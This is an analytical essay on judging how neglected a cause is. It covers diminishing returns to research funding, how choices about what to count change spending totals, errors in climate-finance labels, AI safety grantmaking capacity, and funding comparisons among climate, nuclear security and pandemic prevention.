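In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, adding controls for differences between diseases, scientific approaches and years barely changed the estimates. One possible explanation they give is that NIH cannot tell in advance which areas will be productive. If so, a small NIH budget is weak evidence that research in an area would be unproductive.

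Money for one disease also often helps with another. An extra $10 million produced about 1.4 more patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for other diseases. Cancer funding might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps research on ageing. A disease with a small budget of its own can therefore still benefit from a great deal of research.

Patents are a poor measure of how much good research does. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that $10 million of NIH funding leads to about $23 million in drug sales, but sales don't measure health gains, and the figure leaves out research that changes medical practice without producing a patent. They declined to report a rate of return because it would have required too much guesswork.

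### Drawing scientists into a field

A neglected field often has to recruit its researchers from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of this from NIH's targeted calls, which reserve money for research on a narrow topic. The calls usually offered $2–3 million for work on topics such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children (Myers, 2019, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*). For each call, the 2020 paper compared the money on offer, how similar the topic was to scientists' earlier work, and who applied.

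Scientists' decisions to apply for targeted grants depended much more on how similar their work was to the topic of the call than on the money offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change research direction by 30%. Changes of that size are common in his data, but $4 million is more than NIH awards in any of its usual grants. Scientists who won targeted grants published more and moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

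At that price, $20 million would attract about five established scientists to a new field, and some would leave within a few years. The first dollars in a neglected field may therefore achieve less than a logarithmic curve implies.

Scientists spend grant money on research, so the cost is not a pure loss. Myers concludes that targeted grants may more than make up for the cost of switching, because they attract more productive scientists. In an earlier version of the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, so this conclusion is less settled than the size of the switching cost. The estimates also come from scientists who already had a speciality. Students have less to give up, which is a reason to pay for training when building a new field.

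Funding can also increase faster than a field can grow. NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, mostly because Congress decided to increase it. Carter and Gevorkian report that the sudden increase overloaded NIH staff, and that some researchers added a mention of Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. Such relabelling makes the spending total grow faster than the research.

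### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) followed research over several decades in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that found the same trend outside the United States.

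Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. If progress depends on the logarithm of all research done so far, a field has to increase its effort exponentially to advance at a steady rate.

But the result depends on measuring progress in doublings. Over 40 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. If progress is measured by the number of transistors instead, each researcher now achieves tens of thousands of times as much as in the early 1970s. Ranking problems requires measuring progress in good done, such as deaths prevented or risk reduced, which may not track either doublings or transistor counts.

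Bloom and colleagues also compare each field with its own past, not poorly funded fields with well-funded ones. They show that progress in a field becomes harder as people work on it, which suggests that the total research to date matters more than this year's budget. An old field that now gets little funding can look neglected by its annual total even though earlier researchers already made its easiest discoveries.

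### Good and bad reasons for neglect

A field may receive little money because informed funders examined it and found little worth funding. Suppose, for illustration, that some poorly funded fields have been overlooked, and the next dollar in them does ten times as much good as in a typical well-funded field. Funders have examined and rejected the rest, where the next dollar does a tenth as much good as in a well-funded field. If half of the poorly funded fields are overlooked, a dollar given to a random poorly funded field does about five times as much good as a dollar in a well-funded one. If one in ten is overlooked, it does only about 9% more good. The spending total is the same in both cases, so a donor has to find out whether anyone has seriously examined the field and, if so, why they rejected it.

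Funders sometimes leave a field because they do not value the people or animals who would benefit. Governments answer mainly to their own voters and companies to paying customers, so neither has much reason to spend money on foreigners in poverty, farm animals or people not yet born. A donor who does care about these groups can infer little from such neglect about how good the opportunities are. It is a much worse sign if a funder who shares the donor's values has examined the field and declined to support it.

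NIH spending may be an example. Gillum and colleagues found that conditions associated with substance use or mental illness, including alcoholism, depression, lung cancer and COPD, tended to get less money than their burden would predict. Diseases whose charities raised more money also tended to get more from NIH. Lack of sympathy for the patients would explain part of this, though the study did not test for it. Effective prevention might also explain some of the low spending.

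Indifference can leave a problem short of money and also make it harder to solve. A campaign to protect fish used as bait would have to persuade legislators who don't care about fish. A new vaccine for a disease of poor countries faces less of this difficulty because it can work without changing anyone's values, although somebody still has to pay to deliver it.

Little-explored fields are also attractive because early grants show whether later ones are worth making, whereas another $1 million for a well-studied field would rarely change anyone's plans. Suppose a $1 million pilot project only reveals whether a field deserves more money, and there is a 10% chance that the next $50 million spent there would do five times as much good as the donor's usual grants. In that case, the $50 million would do as much good as $250 million of the usual grants, a gain of $200 million, so the pilot's expected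 value is $20 million. The pilot would break even if the chance were only 0.5%.

This argument works best when the answer comes quickly and a funder has money ready to act on it. In basic research, the wait can be very long. According to Azoulay and colleagues, only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 led to research relevant to a patent within ten years. If a small pilot appears to fail after two years, the cause may be the pilot rather than the field.

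### Whether AI safety groups can use more money

Funders of AI safety research say the field is shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to it in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If spending across the whole field had grown sixfold in those two years and returns were logarithmic, the next dollar would be worth a sixth as much as before, unless the supply of good projects had grown too.

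In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was finding many opportunities it was excited about and approving them faster than before. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. It still expected to turn down many good proposals, and said that staff time was its main constraint. It also wrote that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them.

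Part of the increase goes to existing organisations. Coefficient Giving has encouraged them to plan for larger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. More computing power can let the same researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford. A higher salary may bring in someone who would have worked elsewhere, but if it goes to someone who would have stayed anyway, the field spends more without getting more research.

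Grantmakers are especially scarce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If they distributed $1 billion a year, each would have to place roughly $17–33 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a new entrant, has a similar imbalance, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for AI resilience. By 1 November, it had publicly named three staff members in that programme and had not published a list of the grants.

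Besides judging applications, grantmakers must work out which projects are missing and find people to start them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient Giving staff, explains that many critical gaps in the field have attracted no good applications. Filling these gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among proposals. The team closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work. It has also advertised for recruiters to find founders, and expected a shortage of qualified applicants even for those jobs (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*). In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers new organisations funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million.

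Other funders also gave away more than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, estimated that its 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million. Manifund reports that the fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants. A second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, provided $29 million of this, but Tallinn's $34 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors at once, expected its first round to reach $15–25 million and later raised the figure to about $45 million.

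These totals show that donors found more projects they were willing to support, or had more to give, than the organisers had expected. They don't show what the last few million dollars achieved. The larger round coincided with strain at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and may have caused it. The head of the company that runs the fund said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators wanted to fund had not gone through.

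The evidence from Coefficient Giving has a different weakness, because most of it comes from posts meant to attract staff, founders or grantees. The organisation sees the proposals it receives and rejects, so it is well placed to judge whether good projects lack money. But a funder trying to grow also has reasons to be optimistic, and large grants made in 2026 have had little time to produce results.

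If Coefficient Giving is right about the shortage of people, a low spending total makes an ordinary donation to AI safety look more valuable than it is. The same money does more when it pays to train researchers, hire grantmakers or help a capable founder start an organisation. Someone who could do one of those jobs well may contribute considerably more by working in the field than by donating to it.

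## Choosing what to count

A low total can mean that a problem is neglected, or only that someone defined the spending narrowly. The total depends on eight choices, and an invented example shows how much each can matter. Suppose an analyst is estimating how much the world spends each year on drug-resistant fungal infections. The table gives the running total after each choice, in millions of dollars, and the total a different choice would have produced at that point.

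| Choice | What the analyst counts | Total | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Foundation grants for drug-resistant infections | 40 | 100 (all fungal disease) |
| Whose money | Foundations, governments and companies | 200 | 40 (foundations only) |
| Research or deployment | Research only | 120 | 200 (with screening and treatment) |
| Direct or indirect | Work aimed at the problem | 120 | 600 (with other research that helps) |
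| Stage of payment | Money paid this year | 100 | 120 (money awarded or budgeted) |
| Period | This year | 100 | 1,200 (since the field began) |
| Gifts in kind | Price of an equivalent service | 110 | 125 (donor's list price) |
| Regranting | Each dollar once | 100 | 110 (each grant separately) |

All of these totals could come from accurate records. An analyst who counted only this year's foundation payouts would report $20 million, and one who included all the indirect research would report $600 million. Those totals score 7.4 and 4.4 for neglectedness, so the counting rules alone can produce a three-point gap. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems' overall scores as a close call.

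### Working through the budget

The analyst has to decide whether a grant for a drug against all fungi belongs in the total. The analyst leaves it out and counts $40 million in foundation grants, $60 million from governments and $100 million from companies, for a total of $200 million.

Of that $200 million, $20 million of government money pays for screening in hospitals, and companies spend $60 million making and selling existing drugs. Removing this deployment spending leaves $120 million for research. Research and deployment are often harder to separate. Official statisticians follow the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The manual defines research and development as creative, systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new uses for it. The work must be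 novel, have an uncertain outcome, and produce results that other people could use or reproduce.

Under these rules, drug trials before approval (phases 1 to 3) count as research, but trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Routine blood tests do not count, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug does. For a first-of-its-kind nuclear power station, only the extra cost of its experimental features counts. Investigating new ways to measure temperature is research, but keeping daily temperature records is not. By the same reasoning, inventing a better safety test for AI models would count, but running an existing one would not.

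The Frascati rules separate research from other work, but they do not sort research by the problem it addresses. The OECD groups research by subject, under headings such as clinical medicine and computer and information sciences, so an official total for clinical medicine does not show how much went to fungal infections.

Another $480 million pays for research on crop fungicides and the basic biology of fungi, and some of this research helps patients. The analyst leaves out this indirect spending, so the total stays at $120 million.

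The analyst next adjusts for timing. The foundations' $40 million is in four-year awards that pay out $10 million this year, and awards from earlier years pay out another $20 million. Governments budgeted $40 million for research but paid only $30 million. Companies spent the full $40 million. The field therefore received $100 million this year. The analyst could count awards instead of payments, but adding the two together would count the same grant twice.

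Official figures often mix these stages. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had combined planned, committed and paid amounts and called the result spending. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Climate Change* (2018) reports climate funding as budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. Its figures for 2017 were only what the president had proposed.

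The invented field has spent $1.2 billion since it began. National accounts now treat research spending as an investment that builds up a stock of knowledge, so there is official precedent for measuring a field by its cumulative spending. But the analyst can compare that total only with another field's cumulative total, and few fields have records going back far enough, so the annual figure of $100 million is the practical choice.

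A company also gives researchers free use of its drug-screening equipment. The company's list price is $25 million, but the researchers could have bought an equivalent service for $10 million. The lower figure better measures what the field gained, and it raises the total to $110 million. Before adding it, the analyst should check that the company has not already included the equipment in its own research spending.

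Finally, one foundation gave $10 million to another, which passed it on to laboratories, and both reported the grant. Counting it once brings the total back to $100 million. The same problem can arise when two governments share a cost. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's climate figure for the European Social Fund included money from member states, which overstated EU spending by €1.5 billion, or 38%. Adding the member states' own totals to that figure would count their money twice.

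### Matching scale to spending

The estimate of scale has to cover the same work as the spending total. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is scale × a / R, where R is spending. If someone splits a field into n equal parts, each part has 1/n of the scale and 1/n of the spending:

(scale / n) × a / (R / n) = scale × a / R

Suppose ten species of fungus cause equal harm and each receives $10 million of the field's $100 million. Each species scores two points more for neglectedness than the whole field and two points less for scale, so splitting the field by species doesn't change the total score. An analyst who gave one species the scale of the whole field would make it look ten times as promising as it is.

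A narrow problem can still be a better choice than the broad one that contains it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is a particularly promising health problem to work on. That difference is real, but comparing the best part of one field with the whole of another is misleading.

Dividing causes according to where money already goes is especially misleading. Suppose a dollar does equal good for any poor person in a district, and aid reaches half of them. If someone defines the other half as a separate cause, that cause has no spending, so the ratio of scale to spending makes it look infinitely promising. Yet a dollar does no more good there than it does for the people aid already reaches.

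Counting only one funder's money creates the same mismatch. Foundations provide $20 million of the invented field's $100 million. If their money pays for the same kinds of work as everyone else's, they fund a fifth of the work, so only a fifth of the scale should be divided by their $20 million. Dividing the full scale by $20 million would make the next dollar look five times as valuable as it is.

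Donors can fairly reply that foundation money often pays for different work, such as lobbying a government to change its own policy. The analyst should then estimate how much of the problem this work could solve. If it could solve 30%, and all $20 million of foundation money goes to it, the next dollar spent on it is worth 1.5 times as much as in the field as a whole, which is still an advantage but much smaller than a factor of five.

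### Counting only direct spending

80,000 Hours' rule of counting only direct spending can leave out most of the useful work on a problem. For example, little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but biomedical researchers with other aims probably make most of the progress.

Leaving out indirect spending makes a field look more neglected, and 80,000 Hours relies on the tractability score to correct for this. If other researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling direct spending will solve less of the problem, so the field should get a lower tractability score.

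The corrected score is roughly right. Suppose direct spending is $120 million and indirect research is as useful to the field as another $120 million of direct spending. The field then has twice the effective resources, so the next dollar is worth half as much as it would be without the indirect research. Doubling direct spending raises effective resources from $240 million to $360 million, which solves about 58% as much of the problem as doubling effective resources would. The corrected score therefore values the next dollar at about 58% of what it would be worth without the indirect research, instead of the correct 50%.

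The remaining error grows with the share of indirect work. If indirect work is worth nine times the direct spending, the rule gives 14% instead of 10%. The rule overvalues the next dollar by at most about 44%, or 0.3 points, however large the indirect share is.

The rule fails when the person scoring tractability does not make the correction. Someone might give a field an average tractability score because its problem looks about as hard as most, without asking how much of the work other people are already doing. If indirect help is nine times direct spending, that mistake overvalues the next dollar tenfold. The correction is also hard to judge when direct spending is tiny. Few people can say what a second $1 million for ageing research would add to the enormous amount of biomedical research already relevant to ageing.

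The two rules can give very different totals. GAO examined six agencies that accounted for 89% of reported US federal climate funding in 2014. Of their 533 climate programmes, 18 had climate change as their main purpose, and these received about 6% of the agencies' reported climate money for 2017. The rest went to programmes with several aims, such as nuclear energy research. Counting only the 18 programmes would divide the total by about 17 and raise the neglectedness score by 2.4 points. The tractability score would then have to fall by about as much to keep the ranking the same.

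### Labels for aid and research grants

Governments that give foreign aid use labels called Rio markers to record which projects serve environmental goals. Under the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), climate is a project's "principal" objective if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It is "significant" if the project has another main purpose but the donor shaped it partly to help with climate. The donor judges this from the project's stated aims, not its results. A health programme for diseases that climate change is spreading can therefore receive the marker only if its stated aims refer to climate change.

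A marker applies to the full value of a project. If a donor adds $2 million of flood protection to a $50 million road, the marked total can rise by $50 million. For this reason, the OECD calls the data "descriptive rather than quantitative", though many governments use them as the starting point for their official climate finance reports. Donors also don't mark their general contributions to international institutions, so the marked total excludes the climate work those contributions support.

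One project can have several markers. If $50 million of aid is marked for adapting to climate change and $70 million for cutting emissions, including $20 million marked for both, the total is $100 million. Simply adding the first two figures would count the $20 million twice and give $120 million.

The European Commission adapted the markers for the EU budget by giving each type of spending a weight of 0%, 40% or 100%. The $50 million road would count as $20 million at the middle weight. This reduces the exaggeration, but the 40% is a convention and does not measure how much of the money serves the climate.

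NIH also lets its disease categories overlap. Software matches the text of each grant to the categories, and a $2 million grant on both diabetes and kidney disease can add $2 million to each. Adding up the categories therefore doesn't give NIH's total spending. Because the matching depends on wording, relabelled grants like those for Alzheimer's can also inflate a disease's total.

The OECD has used text analysis in its Fundstat project to find AI research in databases of government grants. Research on AI is hard to separate from research that uses it. A grant description for a project that applies machine learning to images of fungi may contain many of the same words as one for a project on machine learning itself.

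### How often the labels are wrong

Researchers have checked aid for climate adaptation more than most categories. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) compared donors' climate markers with the results of a keyword search of almost 637,000 aid activities. Their results closely matched those of an earlier study, which had found evidence of climate-related content in only about 25% of marked projects. A keyword search can miss relevant work that a donor described in other words, so these results probably overstate the error.

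Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, re-evaluated all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2023), in *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance*, then trained a text classifier on 4,757 of these judgements. The classifier agreed with the human coders about 90% of the time. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, it scored 94% for projects with no adaptation objective and 87% for those with a principal objective, but only 60% for those with a significant objective.

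Borst and colleagues applied the classifier to about 46,000 marked projects from five large donors between 2010 and 2019. It gave 75% of them a lower marker than the donor had. The people who coded its training data had seen only the short descriptions in the aid database, and the classifier treated missing information as the absence of a climate objective. Experts at the charity CARE had read detailed documents for another 117 projects and judged 22% of them overreported. The classifier rated 54% of those same projects as overreported.

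After adjusting for this difference, Borst and colleagues estimated that donors had overreported 32% of projects, with a plausible range of 20–48%. The classifier's 90% accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduced one group's strict judgements, not whether those judgements were right.

Some records were too poor for any classifier to handle. France reported 184 adaptation projects in 2014 but used only 53 different descriptions. One description appeared 36 times, half with the principal marker and half with the significant marker. Translating the French descriptions into English before classifying them cut the estimated overreporting for that year from 83% to 34%.

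These percentages count projects, but a ranking should be based on dollars. Climate Home News' *Rich nations accused of inflating climate adaptation finance figures* reports that CARE found donors had overstated the money for adaptation by 42% across 112 projects. Large projects can make the error measured in dollars quite different from the error measured by counting projects.

The European Court of Auditors estimated the size of this error for the whole EU budget. The European Commission had reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014–2020, or 20.1% of the budget, which just met its 20% target. The auditors estimated this was at least €72 billion too high and the true share was around 13%. More than 80% of the excess came from agriculture. It included €16.1 billion for farmers in areas with natural constraints such as poor land, a scheme that does not directly address climate change.

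The auditors also found that the Commission gave rail projects a weight of 100% in one fund and 40% in others. When the Commission used newer rules to reassess old projects in its infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, the fund's climate contribution rose from €11 billion to €21 billion, although the projects had not changed.

Relabelling can also create a false trend. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, the vast majority of the growth in climate-marked aid came from projects with the looser "significant" marker, while spending on "principal" projects grew only about as fast as aid overall. The Center for Global Development (2020), a think tank, argued that much of the recent increase in aid marked for cutting emissions came from relabelling. Donors have a motive to relabel because rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Some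 donors keep their reviewers outside the ministries that have to meet such targets.

Most of these errors are small on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the EU total from €216 billion to €144 billion raises the neglectedness score by less than 0.4 points. Removing 32% of adaptation money as mislabelled would raise the score by about 0.3 points, and removing 75% would raise it by 1.2. In the US figures, counting only programmes with climate as their main purpose, instead of all reported climate programmes, changed the score by 2.4 points, so the definition can affect the score more than mistakes in applying it.

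Errors distort a comparison more when they run in opposite directions. The total for a field with official labels and a spending target tends to include money that does not belong there, while the total for a field without labels may miss work that nobody has tagged. If the first total is 1.5 times too high and the second is half what it should be, the ratio of the first to the second is three times its true value, which moves the comparison by about one point.

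## Spending on climate, nuclear security and pandemics

Climate change receives far more money than pandemic prevention or nuclear security, both from philanthropists and in total. It is less certain which of the other two receives more, because analysts disagree about how much government spending on public health and defence to count.

It is useful to compare each field's totals for philanthropy, research from all funders, and all spending aimed at the problem. For climate change, specialist organisations publish figures for each. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates giving by foundations and individuals. The International Energy Agency's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) covers research on energy technology. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), written for the research and advisory group Climate Policy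 Initiative, adds up all climate finance. Most figures for nuclear security and pandemics are estimates by 80,000 Hours, but the figure for nuclear philanthropy comes from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors.

For all three fields, 80,000 Hours has also published lower totals that discount spending that does little to prevent the worst outcomes. These are the "weighted" totals in the table.

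| Field | Total | Annual spending | Year | Source | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Philanthropy | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 | ClimateWorks | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Climate | Research (all energy technology) | about $215 billion | 2024–25 | IEA | −0.7 |
| Climate | All direct spending | $2.0 trillion | 2024 | Abraham and colleagues | −2.6 |
| Climate | Weighted | $10–100 billion | 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 0 to 2 |
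| Nuclear | Philanthropy | $32 million | 2021 | Founders Pledge | 7.0 |
| Nuclear | All direct spending | $10 billion or more | early 2020s | 80,000 Hours | 2 or less |
| Nuclear | Weighted | $1–10 billion | early 2020s | 80,000 Hours | 2 to 4 |
| Pandemics | Philanthropy | $1 billion | 2024 | 80,000 Hours | 4 |
| Pandemics | All direct spending | $130 billion | 2024 | 80,000 Hours | −0.2 |
| Pandemics | Weighted | $1–10 billion | 2024 | 80,000 Hours | 2 to 4 |

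80,000 Hours does not separate research from other work in its totals for nuclear security and pandemics, so only climate change has a separate figure for research.

### What climate finance includes

Climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024. About $1.9 trillion went to cutting emissions, $64 billion to adapting to a warmer climate, and $36 billion to projects that do both. Abraham and colleagues count new investment from public and private sources in every country. They exclude trading in existing assets, as well as guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out.

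Much of this money is commercial. Banks and other commercial financial institutions provided $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. Households bought things like electric cars, heat pumps, efficient appliances and solar panels. Only $134 billion of the total was grants.

A donor needs to know whether commercial spending funds the same things a donation would. Someone who buys an electric car reduces emissions, but does not pay for research on cleaner cement or a campaign for a carbon tax. The score is −0.3 if only grants are counted and −2.6 if all spending is counted. The grant total is close to the $100 billion in 80,000 Hours' career guide, a figure that leaves out commercial finance.

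Other choices about what to count matter much less. Abraham and colleagues compare their total with one from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. They count the full price of an electric car, whereas the IEA counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle. The IEA includes $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power and $388 billion for electricity grids. Abraham and colleagues exclude nuclear power, and they exclude almost all grid spending because it is hard to show that a particular power line serves renewable energy. They include adaptation, farming and waste, which the IEA leaves out.

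The two totals for 2024 are still close, at $2,008 billion and $2,031 billion, partly by luck, since large differences happen to cancel out. But adding the IEA's figures for grids and nuclear power to Abraham and colleagues' total would lower the score by only 0.2 points.

Abraham and colleagues give a provisional figure of $2.06 trillion for 2025. Only five of their 22 datasets had complete data for that year, and those five had supplied 22% of the total in 2019–2024. The trade publication OGN News reports that the IEA expects about $2.2 trillion of investment in clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2026. Any of these figures gives a score between −2.6 and −2.7.

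Growth in climate spending slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2.5% in 2025. Part of the slowdown may reflect cheaper equipment. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and the cost of battery storage by 93%, so a flat budget can pay for more work over time. If two fields have the same budget and prices are falling in only one of them, comparing their spending totals understates how fast work in that field is advancing.

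Spending is also very uneven within the field. Nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings. Industry, which includes steel and cement, received $29 billion for all climate purposes, or 1.4% of climate finance. Scored on its own, industry would get 1.1.

If industry accounts for more than 1.4% of the good that solving climate change would do, and is as tractable as the rest of the field, an extra dollar does more good there than in the field as a whole. But industry may well be less tractable. Abraham and colleagues attribute the low investment in neglected sectors to uncertain business models, riskier technology and weaker policy.

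### Climate philanthropy

ClimateWorks estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 to cut emissions, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide. The estimate does not cover adaptation. Helen Mountford, who heads ClimateWorks, put giving by foundations alone at $6 billion in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. Individuals therefore gave $5.7–12.4 billion, and the wide range in the total comes from uncertainty about their gifts.

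Climate philanthropy has grown quickly. ClimateWorks estimated it at $7.8–12.8 billion for 2022 (Beasley, 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*). Both ends of the range rose by nearly half or more in two years. Mountford said early signs pointed to steady or higher giving in 2025.

ClimateWorks' newer range implies that climate change receives 12 to 18 times as much philanthropic money as pandemic prevention, while 80,000 Hours' figures imply six to ten times as much. But 80,000 Hours does not specify whether its $1 billion for pandemics includes gifts from individuals. If it covers only foundations, the comparable climate figure is $6 billion, or six times as much.

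### Energy research as a stand-in for climate research

According to the IEA, governments spent an estimated $55 billion on energy research in 2025, and companies spent $160 billion in 2024. Government spending alone scores 0.5, and the two together score −0.7. Adding the $27 billion that venture capital funds invested in energy start-ups in 2025 could count some money twice, because start-ups spend part of it on research.

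These figures cover all energy technology, including work that does nothing for the climate. The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* database includes fossil fuels and nuclear power alongside renewables and efficiency. The IEA even credits public funding with the success of floating plants for liquefying natural gas. If only half of the $215 billion were relevant to climate change, the score would rise by 0.6 points, to −0.1. But the figures also leave out climate science and most research on farming and adaptation.

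The government figure also covers more than laboratory research. The IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* says that the figure includes demonstration projects where governments report them, and that state-owned companies supply a large share of China's total. Under the Frascati rules, only the experimental part of a demonstration plant would count as research.

The choice of countries matters about as much as the choice of technologies. GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* gives $26.8 billion for 2024, which covers only the IEA's member countries. This is about half the worldwide figure and scores 1.1. The member countries' spending rose by 1% that year, while worldwide government spending fell.

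Some of this research has had high returns despite scoring poorly on neglectedness. The IEA cites evaluations of several long-running US programmes, which together brought benefits of at least three times their cost. Research on geothermal energy, wind and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent. These are average returns on work done up to 2015, so we can't infer from them what the next dollar would achieve. They are still a reason to examine the research within a well-funded field before dismissing the whole field.

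### The dispute over the climate score

In its original climate profile, from 2016, 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent $100–1,000 billion a year on preventing climate change. It cut this to an "effective" $10–100 billion because some of the spending would have happened anyway, some did not focus on extreme risks, and some was badly allocated. It gave climate change a neglectedness score of 2.

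The discount raised the range's scores by two points, from between −2 and 0 to between 0 and 2. 80,000 Hours then used the most favourable score, 2. The middle of the discounted range on a logarithmic scale is about $32 billion, which would have scored 1.

The totals soon exceeded the original range. 80,000 Hours later cited climate finance of over $640 billion a year, which scores −1.6, or 0.4 after the same tenfold discount. The $2 trillion for 2024 scores −0.6 after the discount.

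Some reasons for the discount are weaker than others. A solar farm replaces the same coal power whether investors build it for profit or for the climate, and in both cases it leaves less for additional funding to achieve. The point about extreme risks conflicts with the profile's own argument that cutting emissions disproportionately reduces the chance of extreme warming, and that most existing money was therefore going to a reasonable strategy.

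Bad allocation is a better reason to treat a field as less crowded than its budget suggests, because money that achieves little leaves good opportunities open. But someone who also raises the tractability score because those opportunities remain has counted the same fact twice.

In *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), Martin Hare Robertson argued that 80,000 Hours' score was still too low. He first proposed a neglectedness score of 6 and lowered it to 4 within two weeks. In the scoring table, a 4 stands for $1 billion a year, but he cited climate spending of $463 billion, which scores −1.3.

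For his proposed score, he instead compared spending with need. He cited a United Nations statement that efforts had to grow three- to fivefold, and took the shortfall as a sign that returns were not yet diminishing, although a shortfall alone does not show that.

Hare Robertson's case for raising the tractability score from 4 to 6 is stronger because others can check its calculation. Project Drawdown, a nonprofit that studies climate solutions, had listed 80 measures that would together prevent about 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2020 and 2050, at a cost of $29.6 trillion. Emissions at the 2018 rate would total about 1,110 billion tonnes over the period. Spending $463 billion a year for 30 years would provide $13.9 trillion, so doubling annual spending would pay for nearly all the measures. To be cautious, he assumed that a doubling would solve only 10% of the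 problem.

Spending has since grown much faster than he assumed. Abraham and colleagues' figures for 2020 to 2025 total about $9.9 trillion, so at the current rate the world will reach his doubled total in about 2034. But they put the lowest estimate of what is needed at $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, whereas Project Drawdown's costs work out at about $1 trillion a year. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same things, but if the true cost is six times what he assumed, a doubling solves about a sixth as much, which would remove 1.6 of the two points he added.

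His overall rating depended mostly on neglectedness. He gave climate change 14 points for scale, 4 for neglectedness and 6 for tractability, and the total of 24 was enough for him to call it one of the most pressing problems. If he had used the table's neglectedness score of −1.3 for $463 billion in spending, the total would have been 18.7, which implies that an extra dollar does less than 1/400 as much good as a score of 24 suggests.

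### Nuclear philanthropy after the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, was the biggest private funder of nuclear security until it decided in 2020 to leave the field. Annual philanthropic funding fell from about $50 million to about $30 million. Founders Pledge gives similar figures, an average of $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020 and $32 million in 2021.

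The score for $30 million is

22 − 2·log10(30,000,000) = 22 − 2 × 7.48 ≈ 7.0

Before the exit, spending of $50 million received a score of 6.6. If returns are logarithmic, a fall in spending from $50 million to $30 million makes the next philanthropic dollar about 1.7 times as valuable.

If the total includes government spending and comes to $10 billion, the field scores 2 and the exit hardly matters, because a loss of $20 million is 0.2% of the total. The same exit can therefore look like a major new opportunity or a negligible change, depending on whether the total includes governments.

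Donors can still use the smaller total if they compare it with the part of the problem that philanthropy can address. Philanthropy's $30 million is 0.3% of $10 billion. If independent research and advocacy could solve more than 0.3% of the problem, and are as tractable as the rest, the next dollar does more there than in the field as a whole. That threshold is low, but meeting it doesn't show that a particular advocacy group will succeed.

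Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' profile on nuclear war put it at $57–190 million for 2021, which scores between 5.4 and 6.5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative alone spent $19.5 million in 2022, about 60% of Founders Pledge's 2021 total for the whole field, although some of the Initiative's work is on biological threats. It ran a deficit of about $5.5 million that year but had net assets of $79 million, so a fall in donations did not immediately threaten its work.

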